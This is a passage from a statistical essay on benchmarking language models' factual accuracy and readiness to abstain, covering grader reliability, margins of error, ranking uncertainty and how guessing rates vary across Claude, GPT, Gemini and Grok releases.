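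A difference like this can reorder models. Suppose Models C and D each get 40 of 100 questions right. Model C gives 20 plainly wrong answers, lists candidates without choosing on 10 questions and declines 30. Model D never lists candidates, gives 25 wrong answers and declines 35.

| Score | C, lists count as errors | C, lists count as abstentions | D, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% | 40% |
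| Error rate | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Guessing rate | 50% | 33% | 42% |
| F1 | 47.1% | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| Omniscience Index | 10 | 20 | 15 |

C is worse than D on every score except accuracy if lists of guesses count as errors, and better if they count as abstentions. Haas and colleagues wanted to ensure that models never gain by listing guesses. When lists count as abstentions, a model gains nothing by listing guesses instead of declining to answer, but it avoids an error if it would otherwise have committed to a wrong guess.

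It is unclear how often this happens. Haas and colleagues don't report how many labels changed under the new instructions, and they used the same grader for both versions of the benchmark, so their scores don't show the effect of changing the grader. Models that write long, cautious replies are the most likely to gain from the new rule. Such replies should be rarer under the AA-Omniscience prompt, where models are told to give only the answer.

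### Checking the grader

A grader makes mistakes even with clear instructions. Wei and colleagues read 300 labelled responses and disagreed with only two of the labels. In another check in the same paper, a person answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, although 15 of those were right. The grader therefore rejected under 2% of the right answers, but these made up more than a quarter of the answers it marked wrong. As models become more accurate, grader mistakes could account for a larger share of their recorded errors.

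Jackson and colleagues compared four possible graders with human labels: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, because it agreed best with the human labels, but they don't say how closely any of the four agreed. Even an average agreement rate wouldn't be enough to judge the grader's effect on the ranking, because a grader that is wrong equally often about every model distorts the ranking less than one that is wrong mostly about models with a particular style.

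In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) show how much style can matter. They had three small models answer the same 300 questions from three older sets, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. One person labelled all 900 answers as hallucinated or not. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed well (Cohen's kappa 0.81).

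Seven language models then graded the same answers with different prompts. One prompt treated anything that the reference answer didn't support as a hallucination. Another counted only contradictions of the reference answer and false specific claims, the standard that the human graders had used. The two standards differ when a correct answer adds something true that the reference answer lacks. The table shows the share of each model's answers labeled as hallucinations, calculated from the published error counts.

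| Grader and standard | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, factual correctness | 38.0% | 44.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, support in the reference | 79.3% | 81.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 37.7% | 47.0% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support in the reference | 44.7% | 48.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 35.7% | 44.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual correctness | 29.7% | 40.0% | 35.7% |
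| Llama 3 8B, factual correctness | 22.3% | 20.7% | 12.7% |

With the stricter standard, GPT-5.4 labelled almost every answer from Mistral a hallucination, while Claude Opus 4.7 stayed fairly close to the human labels. Using a strong grader therefore doesn't guarantee agreement with people, because two strong graders can apply the same instruction very differently. Much of the problem came from additional material in the answers. When Valjakka and colleagues removed it, the share of sound answers wrongly flagged under the strict prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini, changing the standard improved agreement with people, but simply making the prompt more detailed didn't.

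The order of the three models was more stable than their rates. The four larger graders (GPT-5.4, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Claude Opus 4.7) ranked the three models in the same order as humans did with every main prompt. Llama 3 8B completely reversed that order under the factual standard, and Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B ranked Mistral ahead of Llama. Self-preference can't explain Qwen's result, since Qwen wrote none of the answers.

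Even the larger graders kept the three models in the same order partly because the models were at least six points apart. GPT-5.4's strict prompt raised Mistral's rate by 48 points and Llama's by 36. A 12-point difference in bias could reverse the order of many pairs of models on a typical leaderboard.

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience ask for shorter answers than these, and their rubrics treat added details differently. SimpleQA Verified ignores an added detail unless it contradicts the reference answer, so an answer with the right name and a wrong date can still be graded correct. Valjakka and colleagues would call the same answer a hallucination. AA-Omniscience can label an answer partial because it is more precise than the reference, for example if it gives a profit of 28.1 million when the reference is 28 million.

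Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking any automatic grader against a small set of human labels that use the intended standard. Their own labels have no category for abstention, so those labels can't be used to tell which graders are reliable on hedged replies. To check a grader for a ranking by abstention, the human-labeled sample would need to include plenty of hedged replies from every model, because a random sample of a model's answers may contain hardly any.

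## How large must a difference between models be?

On a test of 1,000 questions, chance can easily separate two equally accurate models by 2 or 3 percentage points. The difference between neighbouring ranks on a leaderboard may therefore be mostly chance, and comparing two leaderboards combines the uncertainty in both. The gap needed to show a real difference depends on the score, how many questions each model attempted and whether the models answered the same ones.

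### Questions, runs and graders

A model's score depends partly on which questions the benchmark includes, how the model happens to answer them on a given run, and whether the grader mislabels any replies.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from an imaginary, infinitely large pool of similar ones. A model's average score on the test is then an estimate of its average on the whole pool. The variance of that estimate is

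(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n,

where n is the number of questions, x is the model's average score on a question over many runs, and σ² is the variance of its score on that question from run to run. The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from random variation between runs. More questions reduce both, but running the same questions again reduces only the second.

Jackson and colleagues ran some of their models ten times on AA-Omniscience. The standard deviation of the Omniscience Index was below 0.005 for each model, which they give as their reason for scoring models on a single run. One extra right answer in 6,000 moves the published index by 0.017 points, so the 0.005 is probably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would make it 0.5 points on the published scale of −100 to 100.

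This small spread reflects only the variation between runs. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong, so its index has a standard error of about 1.1 points once the choice of questions is included. A run-to-run standard deviation of 0.5 points would account for less than a quarter of that variance. The rest comes from the choice of questions, which can't be measured by repeating the same 6,000.

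Grader mistakes are harder to capture. Random mistakes add to the variation between runs, but repeated runs don't reveal when a grader rejects the same correct answer every time. When Wei and colleagues checked the grader, it rejected just under 2% of correct answers. At that rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy of 55.3% on SimpleQA Verified would be about one percentage point too low, however many questions the test had.

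The standard error also leaves out any bias in how the writers chose the questions. Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o and two other models had failed, so their questions are not a random sample of obscure facts. The margins below are best read as the uncertainty if the same people had built another set of questions in the same way.

### Margins for SimpleQA Verified

If a score is a proportion p of n questions, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If researchers drew many samples of n questions from the same pool and computed an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's score on the whole pool.

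Claude Opus 4 attempted about 355 of the 1,000 questions and got 54.1% of those right. The standard error is √(0.541 × 0.459 / 355) = 0.026, so the margin is 5.2 points. The table gives the same calculation for other scores and models.

| Model | Attempts | Accuracy | Accuracy when attempted | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 989 | 55.3% ± 3.1 | 55.9% ± 3.1 | 97.5% ± 1.4 |
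| GPT-5 | 946 | 50.9% ± 3.1 | 53.8% ± 3.2 | 89.0% ± 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 355 | 19.2% ± 2.4 | 54.1% ± 5.2 | 20.2% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 404 | 17.3% ± 2.3 | 42.8% ± 4.8 | 27.9% ± 3.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 differ by 1.8 points in accuracy when attempted. The standard error of a difference between two separate estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here that gives a margin of 6.0 points, so the difference is too small to distinguish the two models on this score. Their attempt rates differ by 63 points, with a margin of only 3. The results are therefore clear evidence that Claude answers far less often, but not that its answers are less reliable.

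Claude's margin of error is wide because its score excludes the questions it abstained on. The test would need about 2,800 questions to bring that margin down to Gemini's 3.1 points, assuming Claude attempted the same share of them. The two scores also cover different questions, since Claude's abstentions determined which third of the test it was scored on.

More accurate models have wider margins of error on the guessing rate, because its denominator contains only the questions a model didn't get right. A model that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and guesses on half of the other 100 has a guessing rate of 50% ± 9.8 percentage points. This is another reason not to judge abstention from an easy test.

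Two models' accuracies can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so checking for overlap is a poor test. DeepSeek R1's accuracy is 32.7% ± 2.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is 27.8% ± 2.8. These intervals overlap, but the difference is 4.9 ± 4.0 points, which is statistically significant at the 5% level.

### F1 and the Omniscience Index

The Omniscience Index is an average over n questions that each score 1, 0 or −1, so its standard error can be calculated in the ordinary way. On the −1 to 1 scale, it is √((R + W − (R − W)²)/n), where R and W are the shares of right and wrong answers. By this formula, Claude Opus 4's index on SimpleQA Verified is 2.9 ± 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 11.7 ± 6.1. Claude's true index could easily be zero. Abstention narrows the index's margin, because an abstention always scores zero while an attempt can score 1 or −1.

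The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) doesn't apply to F1, because F1 is one total divided by another, not an average over questions, and both totals change with the sample of questions. The usual solution is a bootstrap. A program draws 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates F1 for that sample, repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

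Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for plain averages over many questions but accepts it for more complicated scores. Approximate formulas can also estimate the margin of error for ratios such as F1. One of them gives a margin of ±3.2 points for Claude Opus 4's F1 of 28.3%, and a bootstrap should give nearly the same result. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 28.2%, is effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.

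### The same questions for both models

The margins for differences so far treat the models as if each had answered its own random sample. When both answer the same questions, researchers can do better by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. Questions that both models get right, or that both miss, contribute a difference of zero. If SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores across questions, the paired standard error is

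√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads o3 by 3.7 points in accuracy on SimpleQA Verified. Without pairing the models' results by question, the margin of error on this difference is 4.4 points, so the lead could be chance. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, both models would be right on about 410 questions and both wrong on about 341, while Gemini alone would be right on 143 and o3 alone on 106. The margin would then shrink to 3.1 points, and the lead would be significant. Any correlation above about 0.28 would be enough.

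The published table contains only totals, which aren't enough to settle this. Miller expects even unrelated models' scores on individual questions to be positively correlated, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. He recommends that developers publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations.

When the 13 models are ranked by accuracy, six of the 12 gaps between neighbours are larger than their margins, even under the cruder unpaired method. But if the models were all equally accurate, a reader who tested all 78 pairs at the 5% level should still expect to find about four significant differences by chance.

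The same calculation applies to the current top models on AA-Omniscience v1.1, which has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong and its margin is 3.0 points. If Claude Opus 5.5 has a similar margin, its two-point lead over Fable is significant only if the two models' scores on individual questions correlate above about 0.77. Gemini 4 Carbon's six-point lead over Opus 5.5 is significant even without pairing.

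### Questions that come in groups

The formulas assume that each question is drawn independently from the pool. If several questions concern the same passage or the same kind of obscure fact, a model's results on them tend to be positively correlated, and the test provides less information than the same number of independent questions would. Clustered standard errors account for this correlation. To calculate the squared clustered standard error, we take every pair of questions in the same group and multiply their deviations from the model's average score. We then add up these products, counting each pair twice, divide by n², and add the result to the ordinary squared standard error.

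If results within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error barely changes, but if the results are identical, the whole group counts as a single observation. Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

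The original SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Suppose a model gets 40% of the whole test right but none of those 119. Treating them as one group, though they are under 3% of the test, raises the standard error of the model's accuracy from 0.74 to 1.32 points and the margin of error from 1.5 to 2.6 points. Haas and colleagues removed most such repetition, so ordinary standard errors should be more reliable on their revision. AA-Omniscience might still need clustered standard errors if its agent wrote several questions from the same document.

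Researchers can combine clustering with pairing by applying the same sum to the differences between two models.

### More questions or more runs?

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ².

Here δ is the true difference that researchers want to detect, K is the number of times each model answers every question, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' average run-to-run variances. ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' long-run averages. The constants are set to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none.

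In Miller's example, the models' long-run averages range evenly from 0 to 1 across questions and correlate at 0.5, so ω² is 1/9. With no variation between runs, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000.

Most factual benchmarks, however, record a single right-or-wrong answer to each question, so variation between runs matters a great deal. Under the same assumptions about difficulty, σ² is 1/6 for each model, and the requirement rises to almost 3,900 questions. A 1,000-question test such as SimpleQA Verified could reliably detect differences of about 5.9 points with one run, or 3.4 points with ten. More runs would never bring this below about 3 points, because they don't add questions. Researchers also have to average each question's runs before calculating the standard error, because treating ten runs of 1,000 questions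 as 10,000 independent answers would make the result look far too precise.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, isn't a good way to remove the variation. It changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which more runs can't reduce. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions. Artificial Analysis normally uses a temperature of 0 for models that don't reason and 0.6 for those that do. Runs at temperature 0 would be expected to agree closely, but that agreement doesn't make the score a more precise estimate for other questions.

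### Uncertainty in a ranking

No simple formula gives the standard error of a rank correlation between two benchmarks from the number of questions, but researchers can estimate it by bootstrapping. They resample each benchmark's questions, using the same resampled questions for every model, then recompute the scores, the two rankings and the correlation. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the correlation depends on the particular questions.

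Most changes in rank across the resamples are between models with similar scores. On SimpleQA Verified, o3 leads GPT-5 by 0.7 points in accuracy. If their scores correlate at 0.5 across questions, GPT-5 would overtake o3 in about a third of the resamples, while o3 would overtake Gemini 2.5 Pro in only about 1%. The resampled coefficients also tend to be lower than the original, because resampling adds noise to scores that are already noisy.

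This bootstrap treats the list of models as fixed, so it doesn't measure whether other models would show the same agreement. That uncertainty is large when there are few models. For the eight models on both SimpleQA Verified and FACTS, the Spearman coefficient was 0.98 for accuracy and 0.92 for the attempt rate. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.88 to 1.00 for accuracy and 0.60 to 0.99 for the attempt rate. The approximation is unreliable for so few models, but the intervals overlap too much to conclude that accuracy rankings carry over better than attempt-rate rankings.

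Rankings can also agree by chance, since an unrelated test would put three models in the same order one time in six. OpenAI's accuracy rankings on SimpleQA and PersonQA matched in all three of its groups of three models. These groups aren't independent, because o1 and o4-mini each appear in two of them and all the models come from one company, so the 1-in-216 probability of three independent groups all matching by chance does not apply.

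With eight independent models, a Spearman coefficient has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. The coefficient between error rates on SimpleQA and PersonQA is only 0.40, so we can't tell from these eight models whether the two rankings are related.

### Models from one developer

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence. If two companies have four models each, and on each of two tests every model from the first company abstains more than every model from the second, but the order within each company is random, the expected Spearman coefficient is 0.76. This is just above the threshold for eight independent models. But the tests agree only on which company's models abstain more, and they would agree on that half the time by chance.

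Researchers can reduce this problem by resampling whole companies instead of single models, just as they would resample related questions as a group. With only four companies, as in FACTS, the resulting interval would be very rough. They can also leave out one company at a time to see whether the coefficient changes much, or report the agreement within each company separately. In the imaginary example, the coefficients within the companies would average zero.

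### How noise lowers a correlation

Suppose two benchmarks measure exactly the same ability. Their scores still won't correlate perfectly, because each contains its own random error. Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank coefficient, proposed a correction:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(r₁ × r₂).

The terms r₁ and r₂ are the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability is the correlation its scores would have with scores from another version made of similar questions. If two tests correlate at 0.72 and have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.72 / √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85.

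Reliability depends on the models as well as the test. We can estimate it as 1 minus the average squared standard error divided by the variance of the models' scores. For accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, the 13 models' scores have a standard deviation of 16 points and standard errors of around 1.4, so the reliability is about 0.99. For the top three models alone, the standard deviation is only 2.4 points and the reliability about 0.55. Two tests with that reliability would be expected to correlate at only about 0.55 even if they measured the same thing. (This treats the models' errors as independent. Pairing would make the reliability somewhat higher.)

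Noise is therefore a good explanation for changes in rank among models with similar scores, but a poor one for a low correlation across models with very different scores.

The correction was designed for ordinary correlations between scores and is only a rough guide for rankings. SSP-Bench's ranking had a Kendall coefficient of 0.695 with SimpleQA's ranking and about 0.74 with reruns of its own pipeline. Even if SimpleQA's ranking contained no noise, the correction would raise 0.695 to 0.81. With unreliable tests or few models, the corrected figure can exceed 1, so researchers should publish the uncorrected figure too.

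### Public and private questions

Comparing models' scores on two sets of questions from the same benchmark directly checks how noisy the scores are. Artificial Analysis reports a correlation of 0.991 between 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1. Public scores were 0.2 points lower on average, but they should have been higher if models had learned the public answers in training.

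Random error in both sets of questions can only have lowered this correlation. So if net scores on another test, for a similarly varied list of models, correlated with AA-Omniscience at 0.80, noise in AA-Omniscience would explain almost none of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. If the other test were equally reliable, correcting for noise in both would raise the correlation only to 0.81, and the rest of the shortfall would have to come from real differences between the tests.

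The 0.991 correlation applies only to the net score. A model with 50% right and 40% wrong has the same net score as one with 20% right and 10% wrong, although their guessing rates are 80% and 12.5%. The correlation therefore does not prove that the guessing rate or the abstention ranking is equally stable.

A correlation of 0.991 doesn't guarantee the order of models with close scores. If the 86 net scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, predictions of one score from the other would typically be off by about 3.3 points, which is more than the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

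Scores on smaller parts of a test are even less reliable, so Jackson and colleagues warn against using the original 600 public questions for results by field or topic. For a model with Claude 4.1 Opus's shares of right and wrong answers, the margin on the index would be about 2 points on all 6,000 questions, 6.5 points on the 600 public questions, 16 points on the roughly 100 public questions in one field, and more than 40 points on the 14 or so in one topic.

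## Is readiness to abstain a lasting trait of a model family?

How often a model abstains seems to depend more on the particular release than on the company behind it. Anthropic's Claude models have a reputation for caution, while OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models have a reputation for guessing. Test results from 2024 and 2025 largely support this, but by November 2026 the newest Gemini models were guessing far less on AA-Omniscience than Claude Fable 5.1.

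### Where the reputation comes from

On the original SimpleQA in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 35% of questions and GPT-4o on 1%. Claude 3 Haiku abstained on about 75%, judging by its published error rate and F1. A year later, Haas and colleagues found a similar gap on SimpleQA Verified. The table groups their 13 models by developer, with guessing rates calculated from the other two columns.

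| Developer | Model | Attempt rate | Accuracy | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 20% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.9% | 12.5% | 24% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 98% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 27.8% | 96% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84.0% | 10.2% | 82% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 97.0% | 34.4% | 95% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 99.3% | 39.8% | 99% |
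| OpenAI | o3 | 99.3% | 51.6% | 99% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 96.5% | 23.0% | 95% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 89% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 mini | 40.4% | 17.3% | 28% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 nano | 42.2% | 10.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 32.7% | 95% |

The two Claude models have the lowest attempt rates and the lowest guessing rates. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude models also had the three lowest guessing rates when AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest, at either 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both figures), followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus at 48%. These results cover four generations of Claude and three benchmarks, so Claude's reputation for abstaining wasn't based on one unusual test.

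### The GPT-5 models don't behave alike

The OpenAI models in the table vary much more. GPT-5 attempts 94.6% of the questions, while its smaller versions attempt 40.4% and 42.2%, closer to Claude than to GPT-5.

Small models do not always abstain more than large ones, even though they know less. GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both answer 10.2% of the questions correctly, but Flash Lite attempts twice as many questions and has a guessing rate of 82%, compared with 36% for GPT-5 nano. o4-mini, another small OpenAI model, attempts nearly every question.

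Abstention rates have also risen and fallen across OpenAI's models. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models, abstained more on SimpleQA than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The full o1 abstained on 9% of SimpleQA questions, but o3 abstained on practically none. GPT-5 then abstained on 5% and GPT-5 mini on 52%. All of these results come from OpenAI's tests on the same set of questions, so a change of benchmark can't explain the differences.

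The families also overlap on HalluHard, which covers research and programming as well as law and medicine. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the average hallucination rates across all four fields without web search were 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, about 60% for Claude Opus, 65.6% for Claude Sonnet, 71.8% for GPT-5, 79.5% for Claude Haiku and 85.1% for GPT-5 nano. Within each family, the larger or newer models did better. But HalluHard gives no credit for declining to answer, so these rates provide little evidence about abstention.

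### Successive models on AA-Omniscience

Following several families on one benchmark is a fairer test of whether the trait lasts. The original version of AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis used from November 2025 until October 2026, allows this comparison for four developers. The fourth is xAI, which makes Grok. The table includes an approximate attempt rate where enough figures are available. This rate leaves out partial answers, so the true rate may be slightly higher.

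| Developer | Model | Guessing rate | Attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 93% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 95% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 77% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 81% | 88% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 86% | 94% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | no figure |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 51% | no figure |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | 48% | 67% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 65% |
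| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | no figure |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 48% | 82% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 73% | 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 64% | 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 17% | no figure |

All the figures originate with Artificial Analysis, but several come from other people's reports on its charts. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives the first two Gemini rates. bb.lv's Russian-language news article *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) gives the rates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 come from *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev.

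In six of ten cases, the guessing rate changes by 12 points or less from one listed model to the next in the same family. In the other four, it changes by 25 points or more. A new release therefore often guesses at a similar rate to the last one, but it can also differ substantially.

Google's change is the easiest to interpret because accuracy hardly moved. Artificial Analysis measured accuracy at 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Out of every 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro therefore got about 39 wrong and declined 5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 22 wrong and declined 23. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had declined the 18 extra questions at random, it would have lost about 11 right answers, but it lost only one. It must have become much better at declining questions that it would have got wrong.

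The step before that, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, was the opposite, as factual knowledge improved but readiness to abstain did not. Gemini 3 Pro did much better on FACTS Parametric, according to Google DeepMind (2025), yet both models guessed on 88% of the AA-Omniscience questions they didn't get right. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash guessed on 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*.

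For OpenAI's models, the guessing rate dropped sharply with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra, both at maximum reasoning effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. OpenAI's own hallucination test also favoured Astra, but the company revised the results on launch day. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the revision lowered Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. Astra's rate is well below Sol's in both versions, but the figures are too unstable to establish the size of the gap.

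Claude moved the other way. Claude Fable 5.1 has a guessing rate of 73%, calculated from the accuracy of 67% and the index of 43 that Jackson and colleagues listed in September 2026. That is closer to GPT-5's rate than to Claude 4.1 Opus's. But Fable 5.1 gets about 24 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 31 for Claude 4.1 Opus, because it knows much more.

The Claude figures have other limitations. Fable is a separate line of models from Opus, so part of the rise may reflect a difference between lines. Artificial Analysis also labels its Fable results "with fallback", which apparently means that another model can handle some requests. The firm changed its grader in August, between the results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. I would put less weight on the exact rise from 48% to 73% than on the fact that Fable 5.1 attempts about nine questions in ten.

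### The standings in November 2026

Fable 5.1's results are similar on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, with an attempt rate of about 90% and a guessing rate of 69%. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest guessing rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

Carbon's leading net score of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59%, so it gets about 5 of every 100 questions wrong and leaves about 36 without a full answer. Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and 22 wrong. A year earlier the pattern was reversed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro attempting more than 90% of the questions and Claude 4.1 Opus about two-thirds. The question sets differ, but Fable 5.1's attempt rate is nearly the same on both, so the new questions are unlikely to have caused the reversal.

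Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but that doesn't mean it knows more than the other models. Its net score isn't among the top three, so it can't be above 46. With a 4% hallucination rate, its accuracy is then no more than about 48%, and it must leave around half of the questions unanswered. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but that confuses the hallucination rate with the net score, on which Carbon leads.

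Even current Claude models differ in how often they guess. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and an accuracy of at most about 66%. Its guessing rate is therefore at most about 53%, well below Fable 5.1's on the same questions.

### Why would a developer's models start to guess less?

One explanation is that developers respond to the tests people use. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most popular benchmarks score only accuracy, so models trained and selected to do well on them will learn to guess. Jackson and colleagues apply this argument to the companies as well as their models.

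Suppose a developer has two versions of a model, and each can answer 50 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first declines the other 50 questions. The second guesses on them and gets 5 right. The second version scores higher on accuracy, 55% to 50%, but the first scores higher on the Omniscience Index, 50 to 10. A developer who chooses by accuracy will release the second version, even without intending to make a model that guesses.

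This can't explain why Claude and GPT models differed in 2025, since Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same public benchmarks, unless Anthropic gave them less weight. It is more useful for explaining changes over time. AA-Omniscience penalized guessing in a widely followed ranking, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and GPT-6 Astra, all released after it, had much lower guessing rates than their predecessors. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also released after it, guessed more than GPT-5.

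Developers can also teach abstention directly, possibly with very little data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more, to find the examples that most affected abstention. One example that increased abstention asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply said that a fictional character's number wasn't available. An example with the opposite effect asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the reply compared them anyway.

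The team then rewrote the responses, but not the questions, in 2.5% of the fine-tuning data and retrained each model from the same starting point. The models abstained more on unanswerable questions when the new responses were abstentions and less when they were answers. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a much smaller effect, and deleting the influential examples or counting them twice had no consistent effect. Some of the changes faded as training continued.

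These are small models, and Luo and colleagues tested them on questions without answers, such as when AI will take over the world. Still, if so few examples can make a model abstain more or less often, two releases built on the same base model could easily differ. A developer might even cause such a difference by accident while improving something else.

Reasoning training is a weaker explanation. OpenAI tentatively suggested in 2024 that o1-preview and o1-mini abstained more because they could use their reasoning to identify questions they couldn't answer. But o3 also reasons before it answers, and it attempts almost every question. AbstentionBench found that two open-weight models abstained less after reasoning training, so the effect doesn't have a consistent direction.

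Peter Gostev of Arena.ai, which ranks models, came to a similar view after asking them 100 nonsensical questions, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code would affect customer retention. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 objected to about 45% of the questions and GPT-5.5 Pro, which reasons for longer, to about 35%. Claude models did best overall. Gostev guesses that the difference comes from the later stages of training, but he offers no direct evidence for this, and objecting to nonsense is a different skill from admitting ignorance.

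Training a model on the assumption that it will have search tools could also affect its readiness to abstain, as OpenAI suggested after testing Claude. A model that can nearly always look up an answer gets little practice at declining. But OpenAI presumably trained both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to use search, so this doesn't readily explain the drop from 92% to 51%.

The developers' public explanations don't settle the matter. According to Tom's Hardware, Google says that Gemini 4 Carbon makes fewer unsupported claims and won't make something up when it can't complete an action. That describes the behaviour Google wanted but not the training that produced it.

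### Splitting the variation into parts

A model's readiness to abstain depends partly on its family and partly on its release, so it is useful to ask how much each explains. Suppose researchers test two families, A and B. Each has an old and a new generation, and each generation has a large and a small model. The researchers run all eight models on two benchmarks, with two prompts for each benchmark, and get 32 attempt rates.

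In a balanced design like this, the variance due to any factor is the square of half the gap between its two averages. If A's models attempt 64% on average and B's attempt 56%, half the gap is 4 points and the variance is 16.

| Source of variation | Average attempt rates | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | A 64%, B 56% | 16 | 8% |
| Generation | old 58%, new 62% | 4 | 2% |
| Size | large 66%, small 54% | 36 | 18% |
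| Benchmark | first 68%, second 52% | 64 | 32% |
| Prompt | first 64%, second 56% | 16 | 8% |
| Family combined with generation | 68%, 52% | 64 | 32% |

The last row covers changes that one family makes and the other doesn't. Here, A's attempt rate rises from 54% in the old generation to 74% in the new one, while B's falls from 62% to 50%. The average for A's new models and B's old ones is 68%, and the average for A's old models and B's new ones is 52%. (The example assumes that no other combination of factors matters.)

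If caution were a lasting family trait, the value in the first row would be large and the value in the last row small. In this example, the reverse is true. A has the higher average, but its old models attempted fewer questions than B's old models did.

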